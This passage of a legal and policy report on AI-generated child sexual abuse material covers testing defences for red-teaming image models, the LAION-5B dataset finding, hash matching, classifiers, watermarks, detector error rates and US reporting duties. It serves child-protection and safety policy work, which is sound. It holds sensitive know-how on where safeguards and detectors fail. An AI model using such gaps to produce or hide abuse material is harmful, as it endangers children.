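The final version, in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to people they have authorised to test technology. Testers can investigate whether a tool was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The power therefore covers both a suspected abuse model that police have seized and an ordinary image generator before its release. The defences can apply to making and possessing indecent images of children, to the section 72 offence of possessing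 an image generator, and to offences involving extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation.

The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise someone. No report of any regulations had appeared by early December. A British developer that tests now would have to rely on an older exception, UK Parliament's *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, which requires defendants to prove that they needed to make the image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Checking a commercial product might count as preventing crime, but Hanson's letter suggests that the government did not expect companies to risk testing on that basis.

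The scheme is also voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it but wanted testing to be mandatory. She has a good argument, because careless companies have the most to hide and are the least likely to apply.

#### The European Union

The offences in the 2011 directive cover only conduct "without right". According to its preamble, these words allow member states to provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, but do not require them to. A test that is lawful in one country may therefore be a crime in another. The AI Act's standard for safeguards applies in all 27 member states, so a company may have to prove compliance in countries where running the most direct test could be a crime.

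#### The United States

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking statute against people doing security research in good faith. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, AI testers have no equivalent protection. The department could adopt a similar policy on CSAM testing without waiting for Congress, and could limit it to companies with written procedures. But a later attorney general could withdraw the policy, and it would not bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing if a test image showed a real child.

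Pfefferkorn treats the 2022 policy as a model but wants Congress to pass a safe harbour, a statute that protects testers who follow set rules. She makes the case in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which also notes that Arkansas has made an exception in its own law, though federal prosecutors do not have to follow it. In her *New York Times* essay, as Newser summarises it, she points out that security researchers got their protection only after serious Russian hacks, and asks Congress not to wait for a similar disaster.

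The 2026 bill that deals most directly with testing does not seem to address this problem. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) announced the bill on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE AI Act* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, set benchmarks for preventing synthetic CSAM and NCII, and update them as methods of evading the safeguards change. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes a voluntary testing programme for companies and mentions no legal protection for testers.

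According to the same summary, people harmed because a developer failed to use proper technical controls could sue for $50,000 each, and tools made mainly to defeat those controls would be illegal. Adversarial testers use such tools, so the ban could apply to them unless the bill exempts testing. The bill could therefore increase developers' liability for skipping tests without reducing the legal risk of running them.

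Congress has been more willing to protect companies that work for the police. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which BillTrack50 lists as sent to the House in May 2026, would shield approved cloud companies from claims and charges when they store CSAM for investigators under contract. The bill does not cover model testing, but like the British scheme, it relies on approval in advance.

### Whether people would abuse a safe harbour

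A law that lets some people make CSAM to test models could be abused. Offenders could claim they were only testing a model, or seek a testing job to get access to the material. Test images could also leak, and the images themselves may be harmful, since a model can reproduce the face of a known victim.

The danger depends on how legislators write the protection. If any defendant can plead good faith at trial, many will. Most of these claims should fail on the facts, but prosecutors would have to answer each one. Steven Anderegg, for example, is accused of sending his images to a minor, which testing a model does not require.

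Authorisation in advance avoids most of this, because a person without it has no defence to plead. The British government also plans a group of experts to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). But authorisation suits large companies and established charities. A university group or a small developer of open models may never get it, even though open models are the ones nobody can correct after release.

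A company might also cite its tests to argue that it should not be liable for what its users make. Legislators can prevent this by protecting only the act of testing, so that the company remains liable for releasing a model it knew had failed. With that limit, the case for a safe harbour is strong, and for CSAM the British form looks safer than a general good-faith defence.

### The LAION-5B finding

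Developers can also reduce the risk by checking pictures before they train a model on them. Few did so thoroughly before December 2023, when David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published a study of the LAION-5B dataset. LAION, a German nonprofit, had released the dataset in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers downloaded the pictures and used them to train models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

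Thiel found 3,226 entries that he suspected of leading to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. He did not have to look at the pictures because he used LAION's own ratings to select those likely to be sexual, compared them with lists of known abuse images, and relied on the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline, to verify suspected files. He and Pfefferkorn discuss the legal and technical problems in the Stanford Law School podcast *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*.

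The suspected entries amount to about one in 1.8 million, but the true number was probably higher because many links no longer worked and lists of known images cannot identify new ones. The finding also had legal consequences for anyone who had downloaded the whole collection. LAION had distributed only links, but these people probably had illegal pictures on their own servers.

LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In April 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Stability AI and others signed principles drawn up by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, and promised to remove CSAM from training data and report it. In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset, without 2,236 links that matched lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page at about the same time, but people had been downloading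 and copying the model for nearly two years.

Cleaning the data does not by itself make a model safe. Thiel thought that the abuse images had probably influenced the models, but that even without those images the models could combine what they had learned about sex and about children. Pfefferkorn explains in an earlier paper that a model trained on lawful explicit pictures can generate realistic new ones. Under the Thorn principles, developers should therefore also address the risk of having pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same training set.

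### What to do with an illegal file

A developer that downloads billions of pictures may possess CSAM without committing a crime, because the offence requires knowledge. A scan changes that. Once staff know that a particular file is probably illegal, keeping it without acting becomes knowing possession, and an American online service must report it to the CyberTipline. The procedure has four steps:

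1. **Scan** the collection by hash matching, which compares each file's fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and use other software to look for new material. If the dataset is a list of links, the developer should check the list first and avoid downloading anything it already knows to be illegal.
2. **Isolate** each suspected file. The developer takes it out of the training set and puts it in storage that only a few trained people can open. Nobody should email it to a colleague for a second opinion.
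3. **Report** the file to the hotline with the address it came from. Police can do little without that, which was the complaint about Amazon's reports from its training data.
4. **Delete** every copy when the law allows, including backups, resized versions and files sent to contractors.

An American service has to preserve what it reports for a year, so it cannot delete the file at once. A university laboratory is usually not an online service for this purpose, so it has neither the duty to report nor the legal protection that services get when they report. If it finds fifty files, it also falls outside the defence for fewer than three images. It should call the police or a hotline before it does anything else.

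These rules give developers a reason not to scan their training data for CSAM. American law does not require scanning, and a company that never scans acquires no duty to report. Not scanning does not fully protect a company, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, and developers have known since 2023 that large web collections may contain CSAM. But a general suspicion is much weaker evidence of knowledge than a list of matched files.

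A Senate bill introduced in July 2025 would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in the data they collect, according to *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator John Cornyn's office. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* adds that NIST would lead a voluntary framework and that developers would get limited protection from liability. It also warns that the bill could weaken civil accountability. A victim whose pictures a developer had handled carelessly might then find it harder to sue. The protection would be easier to defend if it covered only developers that scanned their data before training and reported what they found.

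If the scan comes after training, deleting the files does not remove what the model learned from them. The developer can train a new model on clean data, which may be expensive, or keep the old one and strengthen its safeguards. The FTC has required companies to destroy models as well as data, though it is not known to have done so over CSAM. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures, because the company had misled those customers.

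## Detecting generated material

Developers scanning their training data and social networks checking uploads usually start with hash matching, which finds only copies of known illegal images. This works well for photographs that offenders trade for years, but a generated picture may be only seconds old when someone uploads it. Companies therefore also use software that classifies unfamiliar images, checks inside the generator, and labels that record a picture's origin. These tools can flag a suspicious image, but police also need to know whether the child in it is real.

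### Hash matching

A hash is a number that software calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody can rebuild the file from its hash. A company can therefore search for abuse images using a list of hashes, without holding the images.

Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies. The National Association of Attorneys General explains that changing one pixel is enough to prevent a match. Perceptual hashes describe how a picture looks, so a resized or filtered copy still gives a similar number, and the software treats numbers that are close enough as a match. The most widely used is Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which has been in service for more than 15 years, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The comparison usually runs on the platform's servers when a user uploads or sends a file,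 so it does not work on end-to-end encrypted messages.

NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. The repeated review is worth the effort because a mistake would reach all 78 companies at once. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* lists the need to trust such databases as a limitation of perceptual hashing. It also notes that platforms share one database for terrorist content and another for intimate image abuse, but none for fraudulent advertisements.

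Companies can also get hash lists elsewhere. The child-protection nonprofit Thorn sells detection software called Safer to more than 80 platforms. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that its database contains 6.3 million image hashes and 64 million video hashes.

Hash matching saves a lot of work because offenders share the same files repeatedly. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but only 13.9 million of the images and 7.3 million of the videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Once an analyst has labelled a file, the system recognises later copies automatically, which leaves staff more time for new images, which may show abuse that is still going on.

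#### How often it is wrong

The Commission repeats a 2019 estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one picture in 50 billion. Google's figures look much worse. In 2024 its hash matching flagged 1,834 files in the EU, and human reviewers did not confirm ten of them, or 0.54 percent, down from 1.14 percent in 2023.

These figures measure different things. The PhotoDNA estimate covers all the pictures a company scans, while Google's figure covers only the few it flags. Google's ten mistakes could still amount to a tiny error rate if it scanned billions of files, but it did not tell the Commission how many it scanned. Some of the ten may also have been correct matches to an entry that should not have been on the list. Meta's error rate of 0.12 percent is harder to interpret, because it counts only content that Meta restored after a user appealed, and many people never appeal.

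Researchers have also challenged the very low estimates of error rates. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports false matches and a high rate of missed copies in an Apple perceptual hash.

#### Why a new image has no match

Hash matching cannot detect a newly generated image until analysts have found it, checked it and added its hash to the list. After that, it works as well as it does on a photograph. NCMEC has classed more than 158,000 images and videos as generated CSAM since 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation adds realistic generated images to its hash list, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The foundation recorded 4,586 of them in 2025, about 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images it dealt with that year.

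Hash matching can limit the spread of a generated image, but it cannot detect the first copy. The list of known hashes also grows slowly compared with what models can produce. NCMEC's analysts review each image three times, while a user can generate another in seconds and may never send the same one twice.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a previously unseen file belongs to a category such as CSAM. It gives each file a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the software flags a file. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, which are lawful files that the software flags, but misses more illegal files.

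Classifiers can run wherever a company handles images. Social networks use them on uploads, and Thorn offers its classifier to AI companies for checking training data, the images users submit, and the images a model returns. Discord built its own classifier and released it for free.

Customers of Thorn's Safer software processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. Hash matching identified 1.46 million of them as known CSAM, and Safer's classifiers flagged another 3.84 million as possible new CSAM. Hash matching alone may therefore miss a lot, but Thorn describes the flagged files only as suspected CSAM and doesn't report how many a person later confirmed.

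The Commission writes that Thorn's classifier "can be set to a 99% precision rate", and equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of lawful files that the classifier flags. Both figures can be true only in a collection where at least one file in eleven is illegal. Illegal files are far rarer on real services. Microsoft identified about 26,000 among the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024, or fewer than three in a million. Microsoft cannot count the files it missed, so the true share is probably higher, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times higher to reach one in eleven.

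Thorn's totals suggest that its customers do not run its classifiers on every file at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. If they did, the 415.4 billion files would produce about 415 million false flags, a hundred times the number of flags the classifiers raised. Either customers ran the classifiers on fewer than 1 percent of the files, or they set a much lower false-positive rate. Thorn does not report how many files the classifiers scanned, so its totals are not enough to tell which.

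Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, is the only individual service with a classifier result in the Commission's report. Its moderators took no action on 13 percent of automatic flags in 2024, down from 20 percent in 2023. However, most of Yubo's cases concerned adults soliciting children in messages, so the figure is weak evidence about image detection.

None of these rates is specific to generated images. A classifier trained on photographs should recognise realistic generated images because the two look alike, but companies would have to test this assumption. A classifier is no better able than a human moderator to judge whether an adult shown in a fake nude consented.

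### One billion images

An example with invented numbers shows why such a small error rate is necessary. Suppose a service scans one billion images, of which 1,000 (one in a million) are illegal. Its classifier flags 90 percent of these, or 900, and misses 100. The number of lawful images it flags depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Illegal images flagged | Lawful images flagged | Share of flags that are right | Time to review every flag at 30 seconds each |
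|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09 percent | About 8,300 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9 percent | About 840 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 900 | About 100 | 90 percent | About 8 hours |

The share of a classifier's flags that are wrong depends partly on how rare illegal images are. If a classifier has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, almost all of its flags would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of lawful and illegal images. On a service with nearly a million lawful images for each illegal one, more than 99 percent of the same classifier's flags would be wrong.

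The example also makes the strictest setting look better than it would be in practice. It assumes that the classifier still finds 90 percent of the illegal images at a false positive rate of 1 in 10 million, but raising the threshold to reach that rate would normally make it miss more of them. And since a sensible service runs hash matching first, the classifier would mostly be looking for illegal images that are not on any hash list, which are rarer than illegal images as a whole.

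### What human review adds and costs

Human reviewers who check each flag can remove most of the false ones before anyone's account is suspended or reported. All five companies in the Commission's report use human reviewers to check their systems, and Google told the Commission that in 2023 its staff reviewed every possible new image before reporting it. Without review, the false flags go to whoever receives the reports. Amazon, for example, sent NCMEC more than a million flags from its training data and later found that 99.60 percent were false.

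Review does not make up for a poor classifier, though. Suppose that reviewers in the example wrongly confirm one lawful image in a hundred. If the classifier wrongly flags 100,000 images, the reviewers would report about 1,000 lawful ones, more than the 900 illegal ones the classifier found. If it wrongly flags 100, they would report about one. A second independent reviewer would cut the 1,000 to about ten, but reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent, since a young-looking adult is likely to mislead both.

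If the billion images arrived every day, the service would need about 105 people working eight-hour shifts just to give each flag 30 seconds at the 1-in-10,000 rate. At 1 in 10 million, one person could do it. The work is also hard on reviewers, who spend their day looking at suspected abuse. At the higher rate, a stranger would also examine lawful pictures from 100,000 users, perhaps of their own child in the bath.

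Thorn (2026) tries to reduce the delay by adding classifiers that describe flagged files, so that reviewers can start with the most severe cases. This reorders the queue without shortening it, but it could help a child in danger sooner if the labels are accurate.

### Checks inside the generator

Before generating a picture, a company that runs its own image model can check the wording of the request and compare any uploaded photograph with hash lists. It can then run a classifier on the finished picture before showing it to the user. Each check can catch material that the others miss, because a photograph of a known victim may come with innocent wording, and a vague request may produce a picture that the user did not describe. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, Google used hash matching to find more than 600 cases of apparent CSAM that people had uploaded to its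 generative AI products in 2024.

A larger share of a classifier's flags will be correct here if illegal requests are common. Suppose that 1,000 of a million generated pictures are illegal. The same classifier, which finds 90 percent of illegal pictures and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 lawful ones, would catch 900 and flag about 100 lawful pictures. Nine in ten flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred on the billion-image service. Mistakes also do less harm, since the company can refuse to show a picture without accusing anyone. A company that reports every blocked picture loses that advantage and needs human review again.

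Companies rarely publish how often these checks fail, and some services have no effective check. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 155 face-swap services in which 70 percent carried out requests for nude images and the other 30 percent had some safeguard that led to a refusal. The test did not measure how often a given safeguard works.

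A service's checks do not apply to models that people download. Mai and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how the developers of such models can see only indirect signs of use, such as download counts and the sample pictures that users post. These signs are often unreliable because users supply much of the information.

Model hosts may soon be able to judge whether an add-on specialises in CSAM without generating an image. Researchers have developed a method that passes random noise through the model and its add-on, records the activity inside the network, and uses a trained classifier to recognise the pattern. This would remove the legal risk of running a suspected abuse model. But the method only recognises a category of material. A woman who suspects that a model reproduces her likeness would need a test for one person, which Mai and colleagues treat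 as an unsolved problem.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A developer can also mark the images its model generates so that other people can recognise them. A watermark is a signal in the image itself, often invisible to viewers, that the developer's software can detect. A provenance label is a record, attached to the file, of how it was made. For these labels, many companies use the C2PA standard, named after the industry coalition that wrote it.

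Amazon puts an invisible watermark on every picture its own image models produce, offers a tool for checking it, and adds C2PA labels by default. It argues that such marks can help police distinguish generated content from pictures of child victims. Mai and colleagues write that if police find a watermarked image on a suspect's computer, the mark shows which model made it and, with other evidence, may help to prove in court that the suspect created the picture and did not just download it.

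Watermark detection is more specific than a classifier because a detected mark points to a particular developer's model. But the absence of a mark does not prove that material wasn't generated, since companies label their output unevenly and many open models add no mark at all. Researchers also disagree about how durable watermarks are. Amazon gives no error rate for its detector, so an investigator cannot tell how much weight to put on a negative result.

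A mark shows only that a model made or changed the picture. The child in it may still be real, though the way police use marks might suggest otherwise.

### Telling real children from invented ones

Police need to know whether the child in an abuse image is real to decide whether to search for a victim. Investigators with an unfamiliar photograph look for clues to the child's identity and location, and may have to act within hours. Searching for a child who does not exist takes time away from helping real children. ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* reported in 2024 that officials feared this. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Kindesmissbrauch mit KI* (2026), German investigators describe a rise in generated material.

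Mistaking a real photograph for a generated one is worse than the reverse, because a child may stay with the abuser if police dismiss the image. Melissa Stroebel of Thorn told Fortune (2026) that authorities treat reports of real and generated images in the same way. That is the safer rule while nobody can be sure which images are real, but investigators then spend some time on every convincing fake. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), software that alters a real abuse image may also remove details that investigators need to find the child.

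#### How well detectors work

Some software estimates whether a picture came from a camera or a model. The Cyber Crimes Center of the US Department of Homeland Security uses AI tools for this purpose, according to *DHS uses AI to detect AI-generated child abuse material* (Gülen, 2025). Public tests of such detectors use ordinary pictures, because researchers generally cannot collect abuse images lawfully. The detectors do poorly enough in these tests to raise doubts about their reliability in police work, though the results may not carry over exactly.

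*AIGI-26* (2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from current generators. Most scored close to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, and three missed at least 99.8 percent of the generated images. Training on newer images helps only to a limited extent. Five older designs, retrained on the new images, correctly classified between 53 and 66 percent of a separate collection.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs. The pictures had circulated online, many of them with false claims about the news. The systems included dedicated image detectors, specialist models that can also explain their verdict in words, and general AI models that accept images. On 37 percent of the fake images, at least three quarters of the systems answered "real".

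The table gives their results and shows what the same rates would mean for police with a hypothetical set of 10,000 abuse images, 1 percent of them generated. That is roughly the share that the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2025.

| System | Fake images found | Real photographs called fake | Illustration: generated images found, out of 100 | Illustration: real photographs called fake, out of 9,900 |
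|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors, average of 10 | 27.6 percent | 11.6 percent | 28 | About 1,150 |
| Specialist language-and-image models, average of 6 | 38.7 percent | 17.8 percent | 39 | About 1,760 |
| General AI models, average of 8 | 51.9 percent | 5.6 percent | 52 | About 550 |
| Best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0 percent | 1.57 percent | 60 | About 155 |

Even the best system would wrongly flag more real photographs as generated than it would correctly identify generated images. Each false alarm is a photograph of a real child that police might set aside, so they should not close a case on a detector's result alone. The result is more useful for choosing which images an expert examines first, as long as the others are still examined later.

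The general models may also have an advantage on news pictures that they would lose on abuse images. Yu and colleagues describe one that rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the blaze. Information about public events won't help a model assess a photograph of an unknown child in a private room.

Detectors also lose accuracy quickly. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors on images that X users had flagged as misleading. The detectors became steadily worse at distinguishing generated images from authentic ones as image models evolved. A police force that buys a detector based on last year's accuracy should expect it to do worse this year, and would not notice the decline unless it kept testing the detector on new images of known origin.

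#### Generated pictures of real people

Even a perfect detector would show police only that a model produced a picture, not whether the picture shows a real child. If someone used the model to alter an image of a real child, that child may live with that person. Police could overlook the child if they took a correct result of "generated" to mean that there was no victim.

To find out whether a generated picture shows a real person, investigators have to compare it with real people, and there is no agreed standard for how close the likeness must be. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six sets of synthetic faces in which software matched some faces in every set to real people in the training data. Reviewers disagreed about some of the matches and found others with no visible face. Forensic experts can also compare skin marks and the vein pattern in a hand, but it is unclear whether these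 are reliable in a generated picture, since they may not come from a real person.

Investigators recognise victims best when they already know the child, as Internet Watch Foundation analysts do with known victims. For an unknown child, the strongest evidence may be outside the picture. An original clothed photo on the suspect's phone, or a saved prompt naming a neighbour's daughter, can identify a victim an image detector would miss. Police therefore have good reason to check the suspect's device and account before deciding that a generated picture has no victim.

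## Reporting to the CyberTipline in the United States

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires online services that find apparent child sexual exploitation, including CSAM, to report it to the CyberTipline. It does not require them to look for it, and it lets them choose most of what goes into a report. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, added to the offences that services must report and raised the fines for failing to report. No similar federal duty exists for fake nude images of adults.

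### Who has to report

The duty applies to a "provider", meaning an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. An electronic communication service, such as an email company or social network, lets people send and receive messages. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, a remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Congress wrote that definition in 1986, when businesses sent their data to outside computers for processing.

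A chatbot company that runs its model on its own servers fits the 1986 wording well, because its computers process the text or pictures that users send and usually store the conversations. The National Association of Attorneys General writes that the reporting duties extend to AI companies, and the large ones act as though they do. OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports in one period of 2025 as in the same period of 2024. A company could contest the duty by citing a 2005 ruling that the airline JetBlue was not a remote computing service, although it stored its passengers' data. But JetBlue's business was selling flights, not the data processing that a chatbot company sells.

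When an app uses another firm's model, both companies are probably providers. The app's operator serves the public directly, and the model company processes each request and sells access to any developer who signs up. But they have different information. If the lawyers for the Tennessee teenagers are right that an app sent the girls' photographs to xAI's servers, xAI could have seen the pictures and the app's account, but only the operator could have known which customer sent them. If only xAI had reported, police would have had to get the customer's identity from the operator. Section 2258A does not specify which company should report, so each might leave it to the other.

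A model host stores files for the public, so it is also a provider and must report an illegal sample picture on a model's page. Its duty to report a model file is less clear, because courts have not decided whether the file itself can be child pornography. But the duty covers "any facts or circumstances" that point to an apparent crime. If an uploader boasts of training a model on abuse photographs, the host has reason to think the uploader possesses them. A developer that only publishes weights and runs no service has no such duty for copies that people run at home.

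### What triggers the duty

A provider must report when it has "actual knowledge" of facts from which a listed crime is apparent. It does not have to be certain that anyone committed the crime, but a general awareness that users misuse its service is not enough. A moderator who has looked at an abuse image has actual knowledge, while a classifier's score on a file nobody has opened probably does not give the provider actual knowledge. A match with a verified hash list falls between these cases, and companies generally report such matches. The law firm Traverse Legal, in *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?*, advises AI companies to plan inspection and reporting together because staff who inspect prompts and outputs may learn facts that the company must report.

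The listed crimes are the main child pornography offences, including section 2252A, and, since 2024, child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The list no longer includes section 1466A, the obscenity provision that covers fictional children. That section appears in the older text of the list in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, but Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* removed it without giving a reason.

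The omission matters for wholly synthetic images. A realistic picture of an invented child meets clause B of the definition of child pornography, so a provider that knows of it must report it, even if the user would have a defence in court. Cartoons, drawings and obviously artificial pictures do not meet clause B. Sharing them may still be a serious crime under section 1466A, but no federal law requires the provider to report them. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of receiving three cartoons, but a cloud service that found them today would not have to report them.

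The company could still choose to report such a picture, but with less legal protection. Federal privacy law generally forbids these services to disclose users' communications, but makes an exception for reports to NCMEC under section 2258A. A report about a cartoon arguably falls outside that exception, so the company would have to rely on another one, such as the user's consent to its terms. The legal risk is probably small. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, predicted that platforms would report generated and photographed material alike, without sorting it by legal category, and leave the authorities to separate it. The law gives platforms little choice but to do this with realistic images.

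### What a report contains

The company must give its own contact details and report the facts, "as soon as reasonably possible". The section sets no deadline in hours or days. Almost everything an investigator needs is optional, "at the sole discretion of the provider":

- the user's email address, IP address, payment information or other identifying details,
- when and how the user uploaded or received the material, with the time zone,
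- the user's location,
- the image itself, and
- the complete communication that contained it.

Yiota Souras of NCMEC has told Congress that the law requires companies to submit reports but not to report "substantively or consistently". So even if xAI's report on Jane Doe 4's stepfather left out the generated images and his IP address, as she alleges, the company probably did not break section 2258A.

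A company that files a report must preserve its contents for one year, up from 90 days before the REPORT Act. It must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that may give context about the material or the person, even if it left them out of the report. If xAI still had the generated images when it reported the stepfather, it had to keep them, and police could obtain them with a warrant. The company must store the material securely and limit the number of staff who can open it. The longer period is especially useful in chatbot cases, because the conversation may be the only record of what the user asked for.

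### Fines and protection

A provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the limits are $1 million and $850,000. Before 2024, the limits for companies of any size were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. Grok alone would fall just below the 100 million threshold, based on the estimate of its users at the end of 2025. X is above the threshold, and the section does not settle whether a corporate group must combine the users of its services. The Attorney General enforces the fines, which apply to missing reports but not to poor ones.

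The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* protects companies from civil claims and criminal charges that arise from reporting or preserving the material. The protection does not cover intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness, but it generally covers honest mistakes, even careless ones.

The REPORT Act protects people who report images of themselves as minors from being charged for sending NCMEC a copy. The protection also covers their parents, lawyers and certain others, such as teachers with a legal duty to report abuse. A mother who finds a sexually explicit fake of her daughter, for example, can send it to NCMEC. Unlike the protection for companies, the protection for victims and their families does not cover "negligent conduct."

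The rules encourage companies to report too much, because a company can be fined for failing to report but usually faces no penalty for a mistaken report. Amazon's reports from its training data are an example. Nearly all the flags were wrong, which makes it hard to treat an unreviewed flag as actual knowledge, so the law probably did not require most of those reports.

### Why companies do not have to search

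Section 2258A expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for crimes. One reason is privacy, since a duty to search would make companies inspect every user's messages and files. The other is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies.

Prosecutors can use what a company finds when it scans its customers' files for its own reasons. If a statute required the scan, the company would be searching for the government, without a warrant or any reason to suspect the particular customer, and a judge could exclude the evidence. Even encouragement may make a company the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not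 require. The Court upheld the tests for safety reasons, so a scanning law might survive too. If it did not, people caught with photographs of real abuse could also have the evidence against them excluded.

A law requiring an AI company to check its own model's output would probably carry less risk if it only required the company to withhold illegal images, because withholding an image doesn't gather evidence against anyone. The risk would return if the law also required the company to report what it found.

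#### The Dropbox ruling

The Seventh Circuit considered these questions on 5 May 2026 in *United States v. Adam Blocker*, in an opinion by Judge Frank Easterbrook (2026). Dropbox, a file storage company, found child pornography in files that Blocker was sharing and sent them to NCMEC in 2018. The FBI then obtained a warrant and found more. Blocker pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 120 months in prison, but kept the right to argue on appeal that Dropbox's search had been unconstitutional.

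Blocker argued that Dropbox was acting for the government because it had promised to report to NCMEC, which in return supplied detection software. Easterbrook was sceptical. He compared Dropbox to FedEx, which routinely tells the authorities about drugs in parcels without becoming part of the government, and noted that section 2258A lets private companies choose whether to search. Dropbox also had its own reason to search, because customers might avoid a service that distributed child sexual abuse material.

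The court decided the case on a different ground. It upheld a finding by Judge Lee, who was then a trial judge and later wrote the *Anderegg* opinion, that Blocker had consented by accepting Dropbox's terms. Those terms allowed the company to examine files for illegal use and to disclose them for listed purposes.

#### Where the courts disagree

Appeals courts disagree about consent. According to Easterbrook, the Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits have held that similar terms are not enough to establish it, partly because the terms state that a company *may* inspect files, not that it will. He replies that a person who tells police "you may search my house" has consented, whether or not they search it. The Seventh Circuit took the same view in an earlier ruling on T-Mobile, as did the Eleventh Circuit in a ruling on FedEx.

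The law professor Orin Kerr rejects this reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. He argues that Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government, so a contract between a customer and a company cannot define them. Easterbrook's reasoning is convincing for what Dropbox did, since Blocker had agreed that Dropbox could look and disclose. It is less convincing as permission for police to look further, which the FBI had a warrant to do.

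Consent also depends on whether the user accepted the terms, so a defendant could use the California ruling on Grok's sign-up screens to distinguish *Blocker*.

The courts also disagree about whether NCMEC is part of the government. The Tenth Circuit treated it as such in a 2016 opinion by Neil Gorsuch, while the Fifth Circuit disagreed in 2021. The Seventh Circuit assumed that Gorsuch was right without deciding the point. If he was, the Fourth Amendment binds NCMEC's analysts when they open a file.

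The Supreme Court may settle some of this. Easterbrook thought that *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about Google's location data, might affect the question of consent. Readers discussing *Blocker* under the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* thought the later *Chatrie* decision protected location data even when a company holds it, but were unsure whether it would help someone who deliberately uploads files. The appeal ruling in *Blocker* is an exhibit in a July 2026 Supreme Court filing, so Blocker is probably seeking review there.

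#### Files that nobody at the company opened

Federal appeals courts also disagree about when police need a warrant to open a file flagged by a company's software, and this dispute affects AI companies more directly. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) held that police generally need one if Google's software had matched the file by hash but no employee had viewed it. The Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open such a file without a warrant, because the match made its contents virtually certain.

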